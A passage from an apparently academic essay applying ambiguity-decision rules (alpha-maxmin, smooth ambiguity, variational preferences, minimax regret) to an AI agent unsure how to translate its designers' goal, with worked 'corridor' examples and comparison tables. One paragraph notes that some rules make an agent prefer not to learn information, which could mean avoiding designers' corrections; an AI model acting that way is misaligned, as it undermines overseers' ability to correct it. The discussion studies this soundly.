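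This differs from ordinary averaging because the weight depends on the act. The mirror job, for example, yields −1 under translation 1 and +3 under translation 2. With alpha at 0.9, the agent gives translation 1 a weight of 0.26 when it evaluates ordinary work and 0.74 when it evaluates the mirror job. The two weights are equal only when alpha is 0.5. In that case, with two translations and a set of weights centred on one half, the rule is the same as averaging with equal weights.

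The changing weight also determines whether the agent prefers to hedge. Over the bare translations, each job alone scores $3-4\alpha$. An even mixture of the two yields 1 under either translation, so it scores 1 and beats a single job only if alpha exceeds 0.5. With alpha at 0.8, the agent refuses each job alone but accepts the mixture. With alpha at 0.6, it would accept either job but prefers the mixture. With alpha at 0.3, a single job scores 1.8, so the agent prefers it to a sure 1.7, even though the job averages only 1 with equal weights.

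Xia cites experiments by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky in which people sought out ambiguity when they considered themselves knowledgeable. But it is hard to see why designers would want an agent to find an act more attractive because the agent's goal is unclear, and this seems a good reason to rule out any alpha below 0.5.

### Only the extremes count

Suppose the agent has ten translations, and work yields +3 under nine of them and −1 under the tenth. The score of full-time work is still $3-4\alpha$, the same as with one translation of each sort. With alpha at 0.8 the agent holds, although with equal weights work averages 2.6. If work instead yields −1 under nine translations and +3 under the tenth, an agent with alpha at 0.7 works full time, although with equal weights work averages −0.6.

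Hurwicz thought he could justify ignoring everything between the extremes. He gave a proof late in 1951, and he and Kenneth Arrow later published a cleaner version in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online edition 2011). The simplified proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* uses three main conditions, which look harmless when applied to translations:

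- The order in which the agent lists its translations doesn't matter.
- If neither of two acts distinguishes between two translations, merging those translations doesn't change how the acts rank.
- An act that is at least as good as another under every translation ranks at least as high, and it ranks higher if it is better under every translation.

We can represent an act by its utilities under three translations. The acts (−1, −1, 3) and (3, 3, −1) each have the same utility under the first two translations, so we can merge those translations, which leaves (−1, 3) and (3, −1). These differ only in the order of the translations, so they are equally good, and so are the original acts. Reordering the second original act gives (−1, 3, 3), which is therefore as good as (−1, −1, 3). Any act (−1, $z$, 3), with $z$ between −1 and 3, is at least as good as (−1, −1, 3) and no better than (−1, 3, 3),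 so it is equally good.

So (−1, 2, 3) is no better than (−1, 0, 3), although it does better under one translation and worse under none. An agent using alpha-maxmin could therefore pick a dominated act. If we strengthen the third condition to forbid this, the conditions contradict one another, so *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* drops the one about merging.

That is a problem for an agent that generates its own translations, since it may list several that differ only in wording. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes an investor who gives three economic scenarios equal weight. If she splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, she buys a different stock. An alpha-maxmin investor would buy the same stock either way, because duplicates leave the best and worst cases unchanged.

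Alpha-maxmin is much less robust to a far-fetched candidate. If one translation is added under which full-time work yields 1,000, the agent works unless alpha exceeds 1,000/1,001. A maxmin agent would ignore the added translation, because only a bad candidate can change its choice.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* instead gives a weight to every rank, from an act's worst value to its best. If all the weights are positive, the agent never prefers a dominated act. Ronald Yager proposed fixing an overall degree of optimism, then making the weights as even as that allows. For three translations and a degree of optimism of 0.2, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.8, the weights are about 0.68 on the worst value, 0.24 on the middle one and 0.08 on the best. The act (−1, 2, 3) then scores 0.04 and (−1, 0, 3) scores −0.44, so the agent prefers the first act to holding, and holding to the second.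 Under Hurwicz's criterion both acts score −0.2. But duplicate translations matter again, because each one adds a rank.

### Filling the gaps in a partial ranking

Economists used alpha-maxmin for decades without a settled account of which preferences it represents. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci represented a general class of preferences in which alpha can vary from act to act, with a fixed alpha as a special case. As late as 2022, Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues wrote in *Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry* that the foundations of both alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity were not completely understood. They derived both rules in the same setting, where the chooser faces an endless series of similar trials. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025), which applies alpha-maxmin to investors with mixed attitudes to ambiguity, credits Lorenz Hartmann with axioms for it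 published in 2023.

*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, by Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, gives perhaps the easiest account to apply to an agent with several translations. It starts from a partial ranking, in which one act is at least as good as another only if both its worst and its best expected utility are at least as high. The paper compares this to judging young basketball players by their floor and their ceiling. An agent sometimes has to choose between acts that the partial ranking leaves unranked, so it needs a complete ranking. If that ranking agrees with the partial one and satisfies continuity, certainty independence and monotonicity (an act that is at least as good in every state never ranks lower), the agent uses alpha-maxmin with one fixed alpha.

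In the corridor, work has a worse worst case but a better best case than holding, so the partial ranking doesn't compare them. The theorem requires the agent to compare them using some alpha, but it allows any value from 0 to 1.

The partial ranking also orders some pairs of acts that Bewley's unanimity rule leaves unranked. For example, a third option that yields 0 under translation 1 and 4 under translation 2 ranks above work because its worst and best values are both higher, even though work is better by 3 if translation 1 is correct. Under Bewley's rule with every weight allowed, neither act ranks above the other.

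Bardier and colleagues also let the chooser use one set of distributions for the worst case and another for the best, as long as the two overlap. Their example is a basketball fan who distorts the experts' odds when hoping for a win but not when fearing a loss. A cautious designer could consider every candidate translation in the worst case but only well-supported ones in the best case. The far-fetched translation worth 1,000 would then have no effect. In the original corridor decision, if the worst case covers every weight and the best case allows only equal weights, full-time work scores $1-2\alpha$ and the agent works only if alpha is below 0.5.

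### Separating alpha from the set

An agent that holds may be very pessimistic about a narrow set of weights or less pessimistic about a wide one, and its choices may not reveal which. Dembo and colleagues give an example based on an earlier team's portfolio experiment, whose data they reanalysed. One state has a known probability of 1/3, and two others share the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. Suppose a subject's choices imply a weight of 1/2 on the worse of the two ambiguous payoffs and 1/6 on the better one. An alpha of 3/4 fits these choices if the subject considers every possible split. An alpha of 1 fits equally well if the subject considers only splits that give each ambiguous state a probability between 1/6 and 1/2.

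The same happens in the corridor. If the weights run from $0.5-r$ to $0.5+r$, the agent evaluates work as if the weight on translation 1 were

$$0.5-r(2\alpha-1).$$

The ranking of acts depends on $r$ and alpha only through the product $r(2\alpha-1)$. An alpha of 1 with weights from 0.2 to 0.8, an alpha of 0.9 with weights from 0.125 to 0.875, and an alpha of 0.8 with all weights from 0 to 1 therefore rank every pair of acts the same way. Bardier and colleagues report a general result of Hartmann's, that the values of alpha compatible with a given ranking form an interval and the matching sets are nested. For each compatible alpha other than 0.5, only one set produces that ranking.

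The difference can matter later. The agents with alpha at 1 and alpha at 0.8 both hold at first, but if evidence narrows both their sets to weights from 0.22 to 0.78, the first still holds and the second starts to work.

Similar confusion can arise under other rules. *A more robust definition of multiple priors* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, 2009) gives an example with three savers who use a form of smooth ambiguity. Ann saves 78 percent of her wealth and Bob saves 52 percent. Bob's function phi is more sharply curved, which normally indicates more aversion to ambiguity, but his choices also imply a wider set of probabilities than Ann's. Chloe has Bob's phi and Ann's set, and she saves 65 percent, so only about half the gap between Ann and Bob comes from their different attitudes to ambiguity.

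In the setting of Klibanoff and colleagues, bets on long-run frequencies separately reveal the relevant probabilities. An agent unsure of its goal has no repeated trials to bet on, because its designers meant one thing and the question arises only once.

### Choosing alpha for an agent

Blanchet and colleagues chose alpha-maxmin for a study of public planning because it works directly with a set of distributions. Smooth ambiguity also requires a prior over the set, and the variational model requires a penalty for each distribution. Their planner might know each building's chance of collapsing in an earthquake but not how likely the buildings are to collapse together. An agent with a list of translations and no weights on them is in a similar position. It still has to set alpha, but when there are many translations, that takes fewer numbers than weighting them all. With only two translations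 there is no such advantage, because a single number also determines their weights.

Designers could copy the alpha that fits people best. In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed, the best-fitting values cluster just above 0.5, which suggests mild aversion to ambiguity. With that alpha, an agent in the corridor would work full time. But the estimate comes from choices about small sums of money and assumes that subjects considered every possible split, so it is weak evidence of how cautious people want a machine to be.

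It seems better to ask the designers directly. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* determines its weights by asking what sure utility would be as good as an uncertain act. With two bare translations, one such question is enough. If an act is worth 1 under one translation and 0 under the other, its score is $1-\alpha$, so designers who consider it as good as a sure 0.2 should set alpha at 0.8. Equivalently, they want the agent to act only when the possible gain is more than four times the possible loss. Designers can debate this ratio more easily than an abstract degree of pessimism.

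The designers may want different figures for different tasks, such as 2 to 1 for tidying a file and 100 to 1 for deleting it. A single alpha can't provide this. As Ghirardato and Siniscalchi point out, certainty independence implies that a chooser with linear utility has the same attitude to ambiguity whatever the size of the payoffs. The general version of the rule lets alpha depend on the act, but the designers would then have to decide how cautious the agent should be about each act.

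## Averaging and smooth ambiguity: rules that put weights on translations

An alpha-maxmin agent is equally cautious at low and high stakes. A smooth ambiguity agent becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, but, like an agent that averages, it needs a weight for every translation. Economists have argued for decades about whether a decision-maker with no evidence should have such weights.

### How much averaging needs to know

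An averaging agent in the corridor works full time when its weight on translation 1 is above 0.25 and holds when that weight is below 0.25. With a weight of $w$, the agent starts to act at odds of $(1-w)/w$, which is 1 to 1 for equal weights.

So the agent doesn't need an exact weight. It makes the same choice at 0.3 as at 0.9, and a designer who can justify a weight above 0.25 doesn't need to be more precise. A wrong weight matters only if it falls on the opposite side of 0.25 from a reasonable one, and the loss can be much larger in one direction than the other. An agent that uses 0.5 when 0.2 would have been reasonable works full time, for an average of −0.2 instead of 0. If it uses 0.2 when 0.9 would have been reasonable, it holds and gives up an average of 2.6.

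### The case for weights

Bayesians hold that a chooser should express every uncertainty as a probability. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) summarise the argument from Savage's axioms that even people who don't know the probabilities should adopt some, because nothing else satisfies the axioms. The disputed axiom is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect how they rank. So if two acts are equally good under translation 3, how good they are under that translation shouldn't affect how the AI ranks them.

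Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) shows what can happen to a chooser who rejects the principle. Its example uses coloured balls, but it works equally well with the three translations that led a maxmin agent to abandon its plan. Translation 1 has a weight of 1/3, and translations 2 and 3 share the rest in unknown proportions. Job A yields 10 under translation 1 only, and job B yields 10 under translation 2 only. The agent can first buy a backup that yields 10 under translation 3. It then learns whether translation 3 is correct, and if it isn't, the agent picks a job.

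A maxmin agent compares whole plans by their worst averages. Job A without the backup guarantees 3.33. The backup followed by job B guarantees 6.67 minus the price. If the backup costs 3, the agent buys it and plans to do job B. If it costs 4, the agent doesn't buy it and plans to do job A. Suppose translation 3 then turns out to be wrong. The agent faces the same two jobs with the same information in either case, but it does job B if it has already spent 3 on a useless backup and job A if it hasn't, so its choice depends on a sunk cost, which economics students are taught to ignore.

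An agent that reconsiders after the news avoids the sunk-cost error, but it abandons its plan again and switches to job A after buying the backup. If it foresees the switch, it may prefer not to learn whether translation 3 is correct, because without that news it would keep to its plan. If it doesn't foresee the switch, it can end up worse off than necessary under every translation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein direct these criticisms at maxmin, smooth ambiguity and similar models, not at minimax regret or Bewley's rule. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that aversion to ambiguity doesn't make Ellsberg's choices rational. He proposes that a rational chooser should aim for robustness instead, and argues that robust choice may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

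The sunk-cost example seems less damaging for an artificial agent than for a person, because designers can make the agent keep to the plan that its own rule ranks best. Aversion to information is more worrying in an agent that should welcome its designers' corrections.

Bayesians also point out that an agent can refuse to state a weight and still act as if it had one. Over the bare translations, a maxmin agent holds even at odds of a million to 1. An averaging agent would do the same only if its weight on translation 1 were below about one in a million. Holding is still a choice, and it is hard to see what could justify such an extreme weight when nothing distinguishes the translations.

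A related complaint is that maxmin isn't reliably cautious, because it takes the worst case over translations but averages over outcomes within each one. Suppose that under both translations, a long shot yields a utility of 200 with a probability of 1 percent and -1 otherwise, for an expected utility of 1.01. A safe job yields 1 under translation 1 and 5 under translation 2. The maxmin agent takes the long shot, which loses 99 percent of the time, because its expected utility of 1.01 exceeds the safe job's worst case of 1. On the Bayesian view, caution belongs in the utilities, so the designers should give a dreadful loss a large negative utility and let the agent average.

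Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that so many people make Ellsberg's choices because they apply a habit from daily life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds, to an experiment where nobody can. If that is right, the habit is a poor model for an agent unsure of its goal, because no opponent decides, after the agent has acted, which translation its designers meant.

### The case against weights

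Even with good data, probability estimates may disagree. Gilboa and Marinacci enter the details of two imaginary 70-year-old smokers, John and Lisa, into five online calculators of heart disease risk. John's estimates range from 25 to 53 percent and Lisa's from 11 to 27 percent. These calculators draw on many past cases, but an agent choosing between translations has none, since its designers wrote one goal and never considered how to translate it.

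Savage's axioms require the chooser to have some probability but don't indicate which, so they don't help here. Gilboa and Marinacci report an argument, which Gilboa developed with Postlewaite and Schmeidler, that good reasons for a particular probability would lead other people to accept it too. Without such reasons the choice is arbitrary, and it may be more rational to admit ignorance, which a Bayesian has no way to do, than to base a weighty decision on that probability.

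If translations that fit equally well get equal weight, each one's weight depends on how finely the chooser divides the possibilities, as with the investor who split a scenario by whether there is life on Mars. In the corridor, splitting translation 2 into four versions cuts translation 1's weight to 1/5, so the agent stops working. Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that equal weights are tempting for Ellsberg's urns, where the information about the colours is perfectly symmetric, but they consider those examples misleadingly neat.

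The economist George Shackle saw a similar difficulty in the 1940s. He wanted a measure of belief under which a person could fully accept a new hypothesis without accepting any old one less (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*). Probabilities can't do this because they have to sum to 1, so each new translation the agent thinks of must take weight from the others.

These objections are strong, but they favour the other rules less than they may seem to, because a set of weights, an alpha or a list of translations can be just as arbitrary. The objections do support treating a weight on a translation as less solid than the probability of a coin toss.

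### Two stages

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a way to do that. Their chooser is unsure which of several probability distributions is right and has a weight for each. With translations in place of distributions, the rule has two stages:

1. Calculate the act's expected utility $u_i(f)$ under each translation $i$.
2. Apply an increasing function $\phi$ to each of these utilities, and take the weighted average of the results.

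The score of act $f$ is therefore

$$V(f)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi\big(u_i(f)\big).$$

If $\phi$ is a straight line, this rule is the same as averaging. If $\phi$ is concave, a fall in utility lowers the score by more than an equal rise increases it, so the agent prefers the act whose utility varies less across translations when two acts have the same average.

In an earlier draft, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) give the example of someone who consults several experts. She thinks a particular expert has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed, but she trusts this figure much less than a known 20 percent chance in a lottery, so she wants to be more careful with it. Under the axioms, the chooser maximises expected utility both over lotteries with known odds and over bets on which distribution is right, but she may be more averse to risk with the bets. A consistency condition connects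 the two by treating any act as a bet that pays, for each distribution, the sure amount the act would be worth if that distribution were right. The function $\phi$ is concave exactly when she is more averse to risk with the bets than with the lotteries.

The attraction of the model is that it separates the ambiguity a chooser perceives from her attitude to it. The weights describe the first and $\phi$ describes the second. A maxmin agent's set of weights mixes the two, but under smooth ambiguity two agents with the same weights can differ in caution alone. Agent A is more averse to ambiguity than agent B if A's $\phi$ is a concave transformation of B's. Where $\phi$ is smooth enough, this means that A has a higher value of

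$$\lambda(u)=-\frac{\phi''(u)}{\phi'(u)}$$

at every utility level. For an AI's designers, the separation would mean setting $\phi$ once and leaving it alone, while any evidence about the goal changed only the weights.

### Which curve to use

The exponential function $\phi(u)=-e^{-\theta u}$ has $\lambda(u)=\theta$ everywhere. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, apart from the straight line, it is the only concave shape for which adding the same constant to every utility never changes a choice. The logarithm lacks this property. In one of their examples, a chooser with $\phi(u)=\ln u$ prefers a sure 0.18 to an act worth 0.1 or 0.3 with equal weights. Adding 50 to every utility reverses her preference, because the logarithm is much straighter at 50 than near zero. Since the zero point of utility is a convention, choices should not depend on it, which favours the exponential.

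Designers could find $\theta$ by asking themselves what sure utility would be just as good as an act worth 1 under one translation and 0 under another, with equal weights on the two. An averaging agent would answer 0.5. An answer of 0.44 corresponds to $\theta=0.5$, 0.38 to $\theta=1$, and 0.28 to $\theta=2$.

### Working less, but at the same odds

With weight $w$ on translation 1, working a share $x$ of the time scores

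$$V(x)=-w\,e^{-\theta Gx}-(1-w)\,e^{\theta Lx}.$$

The score is concave in $x$, so it peaks where its derivative is zero:

$$\theta wG\,e^{-\theta Gx}=\theta(1-w)L\,e^{\theta Lx}.$$

Dividing both sides by $\theta(1-w)L\,e^{-\theta Gx}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$x=\frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{wG}{(1-w)L}\right)}{\theta(G+L)},$$

capped at 0 and 1. In the corridor with equal weights, this is $\ln 3/(4\theta)$. The table also includes the case where the agent must work full time or not at all, with the loss fixed at 1.

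| Theta | Choice of $x$ | Worst-case regret | Average shortfall | Works if the odds exceed | Works full time, if it can't divide the job, when the odds exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.73 | 1 | never works |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.59 | 0.86 | 1 | never works |

The fifth column is the most important. The formula gives a positive $x$ whenever $wG$ exceeds $(1-w)L$, which is the same condition as for averaging and doesn't depend on $\theta$. Making the agent more cautious therefore reduces how much it does, but it still starts to act at the same odds as an agent with no aversion to ambiguity.

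The reason is that a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. For small $x$ and equal weights, working is worth about as much as a sure utility of

$$x-2\theta x^2.$$

The first term is the average gain, and the second is the penalty for ambiguity. At $\theta=1$, the penalty removes 20 percent of the gain when $x$ is 0.1, but only 2 percent when $x$ is 0.01. So for any smooth $\phi$, some small amount of work is always worthwhile if the average gain is positive. Maxmin over a set of weights has a kink at zero, so its penalty shrinks only in proportion to $x$. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, the average gain from even a minute of work is negative under the worst weight.

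A smooth agent therefore has no band of inaction. If it could also do the opposite job, there would be only one exact fee at which it did neither. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, counts this against the model, because kinks help to explain puzzling behaviour in asset markets and experimenters have found signs of them in portfolio choices. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that kinks may matter but are separate from ambiguity aversion. A designer who raises $\theta$ will get an agent that interferes a little with almost everything, rather than one that leaves things alone when in doubt.

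The exponential can also make the agent work less when work becomes more attractive. In the formula, $x(G+L)$ is the gap between the agent's utilities under the two translations, and this gap grows only with the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the loss is 1, the weights are equal and $\theta=1$. If the gain rises from 3 to 100, the agent cuts its working time from 27 percent to 5 percent. Its worst-case regret is then about 95, whereas under minimax regret it would be below 1.

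A logarithm avoids this. With $\phi(u)=\ln(1+u)$, equal weights, a loss of 1 and a gain of $G$, the agent works $\tfrac12(1-1/G)$ of the time, which rises from 33 percent to almost 50 percent as the gain rises from 3 to 100. Here too, the agent starts working at odds of 1 to 1. But this function is defined only for utilities above −1, and the agent's choices depend on where the designers set the zero of the utility scale.

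### When the job can't be divided

If the agent must work full time or hold, it can't rely on the nearly straight part of the curve. With equal weights, full-time work beats holding if

$$\tfrac12 e^{-3\theta}+\tfrac12 e^{\theta}<1,$$

which is true for $\theta$ below about 0.61. At $\theta=1$, the agent holds unless its weight on translation 1 exceeds 0.64, whereas an averaging agent needs only 0.25.

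The required odds now depend on the size of the loss as well. At $\theta=1$ with equal weights, the agent accepts a possible loss of 0.1 at odds above 1.11 to 1, and a possible loss of 0.6 at odds above about 2.9 to 1. Designers can therefore get an agent that tidies files freely but refuses to delete them without very good odds, which a single alpha can't provide. The drawback is that above a certain loss, about 0.7 in this example, the agent holds at any odds, as a maxmin agent does.

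Randomising restores the original answer. If the agent commits to a random draw that makes it work for the whole period with probability 0.27, its expected utility under each translation is the same as when it works 27 percent of the time, and $\phi$ applies only after the agent has calculated those expectations. As under minimax regret, the draw has to be binding, because at $\theta=1$ an agent that draws "work" and then reconsiders would rather hold.

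### From averaging to maxmin

For the exponential, we can convert an act's score into the sure utility that would be just as good:

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\theta u_i(f)}.$$

As $\theta$ approaches zero, the value approaches the weighted average. As $\theta$ grows, the translation with the lowest utility dominates the sum, and the value approaches the worst case. Some experimenters have trained agents on a soft minimum of this kind. With two equally weighted translations, the value is never more than $0.69/\theta$ above the worst case. Full-time work in the corridor is worth as much as a sure utility of 0.80 at $\theta=0.1$, −0.33 at $\theta=1$ and −0.93 at $\theta=10$.

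Klibanoff and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the coefficient $\lambda$ rises without limit at every utility level, the chooser eventually prefers an act with a strictly better worst case to one with a worse one. In the limit the weights stop mattering, except that a translation with zero weight still doesn't count. As $\theta$ rises, an agent that can divide its time gradually does less work, but at every finite $\theta$ it still does some at any odds above 1 to 1. In the limit it does none, whatever the odds.

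### Two urns and a dispute about the weights

Epstein's main objection concerns the separation of weights from attitude. He describes an urn of three balls, one labelled r and the other two labelled b or g in unknown proportions. A draw from it determines the contents of a second urn, which always has one red ball. The other two balls in the second urn are both blue if the draw is b, both green if it is g, and one of each if it is r. Someone who dislikes ambiguity would prefer betting on red to betting on blue in the second urn and, for the same reason, betting on r to betting on b in the first.

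The smooth model allows the first preference but, as Epstein applies it, not the second. Its axioms require expected utility for bets on what the second urn contains, and those are the same as bets on the label drawn from the first. Epstein finds this backwards, because the chooser knows less about the first urn. The objection matters for an agent with several translations, because the axioms require it to treat bets on which translation is correct as bets with ordinary probabilities, which it doesn't have.

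He also argues that $\phi$ can't be measured in one setting and used in another. Suppose the first urn has 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r, and the chooser then learns that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 are labelled g. The situation is now less ambiguous, so a bet on blue should be worth more. But by symmetry the weights on the three labels are one third each before and after the news. So only $\phi$ can have changed, even though it was supposed to describe the person, not the urn. If he is right, designers who set $\theta$ by answering a question about a simple act have no reason to think the answer applies in other settings.

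Klibanoff and colleagues reply that Epstein's list of states is too short, because it leaves out the contents of the first urn. They use a version with six balls, two of them labelled r, so the number of b balls can be anything from 0 to 4. The weights should then be on these five possibilities. News that there is at least one b and one g rules out two of them, which changes the weights but not $\phi$. All the preferences that Epstein considers natural then follow, including the preference for r over b.

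This reply seems to answer the objection about urns, but designers must now decide which part of the agent's uncertainty counts as ambiguity and which part as ordinary risk. The agent's behaviour depends on that choice, and neither the old model nor the new one settles it. In the corridor, the agent could apply $\phi$ to the two translations directly, and with equal weights and $\theta=1$ it works 27 percent of the time. It could instead treat the weight on translation 1 as the unknown, with 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely. Full-time work then averages −0.2 or 2.2, and the formula gives $x=\ln 11/2.4$, or 0.999, so the agent works almost full time. If the designers had tossed a fair coin to decide which translation they meant, there would be no ambiguity, and the agent should work full time. The overall weight on translation 1 is one half in all three cases.

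Epstein's second thought experiment compares the rules more directly. Two urns, filled by people who had no contact with each other, each contain red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A bettor can put the whole stake on drawing red from one urn, or half on drawing red from each. Epstein sees no value in splitting the stake, because neither bet hedges the other. Klibanoff and colleagues think splitting is worthwhile for the same reason that spreading money over independent investments is. They cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Sujoy Mukerji that found evidence of this preference in people averse to ambiguity.

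Suppose an agent has two corridors, each with its own disputed cell, and the right answers for the two cells are independent. If it divides its time equally, its utility is 3, 1 or −1, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The worst case is still −1, so a maxmin agent sees no improvement over full-time work in one corridor. For a smooth agent with $\theta=1$, the value rises from a sure −0.33 to a sure 0.13, so working full time across both corridors is better than holding. An agent with many small and unrelated ambiguities would therefore act quite freely under smooth ambiguity, which seems right, since it is very unlikely to be wrong about all of them.

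### Penalties on the weights

*Variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, reach a similar result by a different route. As Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, explain, the chooser considers every distribution but adds a penalty to those she finds less plausible, then takes the worst case. For weights $q$ on the translations, the score is

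$$\min_q\Big[\sum_i q_i\,u_i(f)+c(q)\Big].$$

If the penalty $c(q)$ is zero inside some set and infinite outside it, this rule is maxmin over that set. *Multiplier preferences*, which grew out of work by Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, start from reference weights $w$ and use the penalty $D(q\,\|\,w)/\theta$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to compare models. Solving for the worst $q$ gives exactly the soft minimum above, so a multiplier agent and an exponential smooth agent always make the same choice when the uncertainty is over translations. In the corridor with equal weights and $\theta=1$, full-time work would lower the worst-case weight on translation 1 from 0.5 to 0.02. At the agent's actual choice of 0.27, that weight is exactly 0.25, the weight at which an averaging agent is indifferent between working and holding.

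## Action permitted and value lost when the decision changes

In the corridor decision, the agent's choice ranges from holding to full-time work, depending on the rule. The table compares the rules, using equal weights wherever a rule or measure needs them. Worst utility is the agent's utility under the less favourable translation. The last column gives the odds of gain to loss above which the agent does some work.

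| Rule | Choice of $x$ | Worst utility | Worst-case regret | Average shortfall | Works if the odds exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maxmin, bare translations | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | never works |
| Maxmin, weights 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Maxmin, weights 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
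| Alpha-maxmin, alpha 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Smooth ambiguity, theta 1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 2.18 | 0.73 | 1 |

Working less than 0.75 of the time gives both a higher worst-case regret and a higher average shortfall than working 0.75 of the time. An agent that holds, or works only 27 percent of the time, does get a better worst-case utility. Above 0.75 the two measures conflict. Going from 0.75 to full-time work raises worst-case regret by 0.25 and lowers the average shortfall by 0.25, so a designer could reasonably choose either averaging or minimax regret here.

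### Four sets of stakes

The next table keeps equal weights and changes the gain and loss per unit of time worked. Each entry is the agent's choice of $x$.

| Rule | Gain 3, loss 1 | Gain 1, loss 1 | Gain 1, loss 3 | Gain 3, loss 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | any | 0 | 0 |
| Maxmin, bare translations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
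| Smooth ambiguity, theta 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the minimax regret agent works a quarter of the time, while all the other agents hold. This lowers its worst-case regret from 1 to 0.75 and its average value by 0.25. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 10, working some of the time lowers its worst-case regret from 3 to 2.31 but lowers its average value by 0.81, which is a poor trade for anyone who accepts equal weights.

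The rules therefore have no fixed order from most to least cautious. Minimax regret permits less work than averaging at good odds and more at bad ones. The order of alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity also depends on the odds. With a gain of 1.2 and a loss of 1, the smooth agent works 8 percent of the time and the alpha-maxmin agent holds, but when the gain is three times the loss, the alpha-maxmin agent works far more than the smooth agent. Maxmin over the bare translations always permits the least work, but only because holding has a guaranteed value of 0.

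*Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) studies how to assign treatments to people when the data give only upper and lower bounds on a treatment's effect. It describes minimax regret as "opportunistic" rather than optimistic or pessimistic. If the planner's set of possible policies is rich enough, then under both minimax regret and one version of Hurwicz's criterion, the planner should treat everyone whose bounds have a positive midpoint. If the set is too restricted, the two rules can differ, because minimax regret gives priority to people for whom the effect is clearly good or clearly bad.

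Minimax regret permits work at poor odds only if the agent can do part of a job. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, Manski (2024) considers a planner who must choose one of two policies in full. Everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1. The planner knows the average utility under the status quo and, from a compulsory vote, how many people would prefer a proposed policy. These facts bound the new policy's average utility but never settle which policy is better. Maxmin keeps the status quo whatever the vote. Minimax regret adopts the proposal if its share of the vote exceeds the status quo's average utility. Averaging does the same if it uses the midpoint of the bounds as its estimate.

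Suppose everyone has a utility of 0.7 now and 60 percent vote for change. Average utility after the change could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.88, so the change could raise it by up to 0.18 or lower it by up to 0.28. Minimax regret keeps the status quo, even though most people voted for change. If the planner could divide the population between the two policies, the same rule would give the new policy to 39 percent of people.

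### Two projects at once

Project A is the corridor job, worth 3 under the first translation and −1 under the second. Project B is the mirror job, worth −1 under the first and 3 under the second. The agent now has time to do both in full, which is worth 2 under either translation. As before, a maxmin agent refuses each job on its own but accepts them together.

A minimax regret agent that considers the two projects separately does 0.75 of each, for a total utility of 1.5 under either translation. It could have got 3 by doing only the project that the correct translation favours, so its worst-case regret is 1.5. If it considers the projects together, it does all of both, and its worst-case regret falls to 1. Manski notes that maxmin and minimax regret agree only in special cases. They agree here because the best achievable utility is 3 under both translations, so the plan with the highest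 worst-case utility also has the lowest worst-case regret. The smooth agent does 27 percent of each project when it considers them separately, and all of both when it considers them together.

The averaging agent does both projects whether it considers them separately or together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021), a study of people who make related decisions separately, shows that separate and joint choices are guaranteed to match only under special preferences, such as linear utility or constant absolute risk aversion. The exponential version of smooth ambiguity has constant absolute ambiguity aversion, but its separate and joint choices can still differ when the same unknown translation determines the value of both projects. If each project depended on its own unrelated ambiguity, the smooth agent would do 27 percent of each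 either way.

Considering projects together can also make an agent do less. Anderson and Zachary's planner approved two identical projects when considering them separately, but only one when considering them jointly. A similar effect explains part of minimax regret's odd behaviour at poor odds. For example, a good job might gain 3 or lose 1, and a poor job might gain 1 or lose 3, with both gains occurring under translation 1. If the agent considers the jobs separately, it does 0.75 of the good job and 0.25 of the poor one, and its total worst-case regret is 1.5. If it considers them together, it does all of the good job and none of the poor one, which reduces its worst-case regret to 1 and its average shortfall from 0.5 to 0.

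### Offers that arrive in sequence

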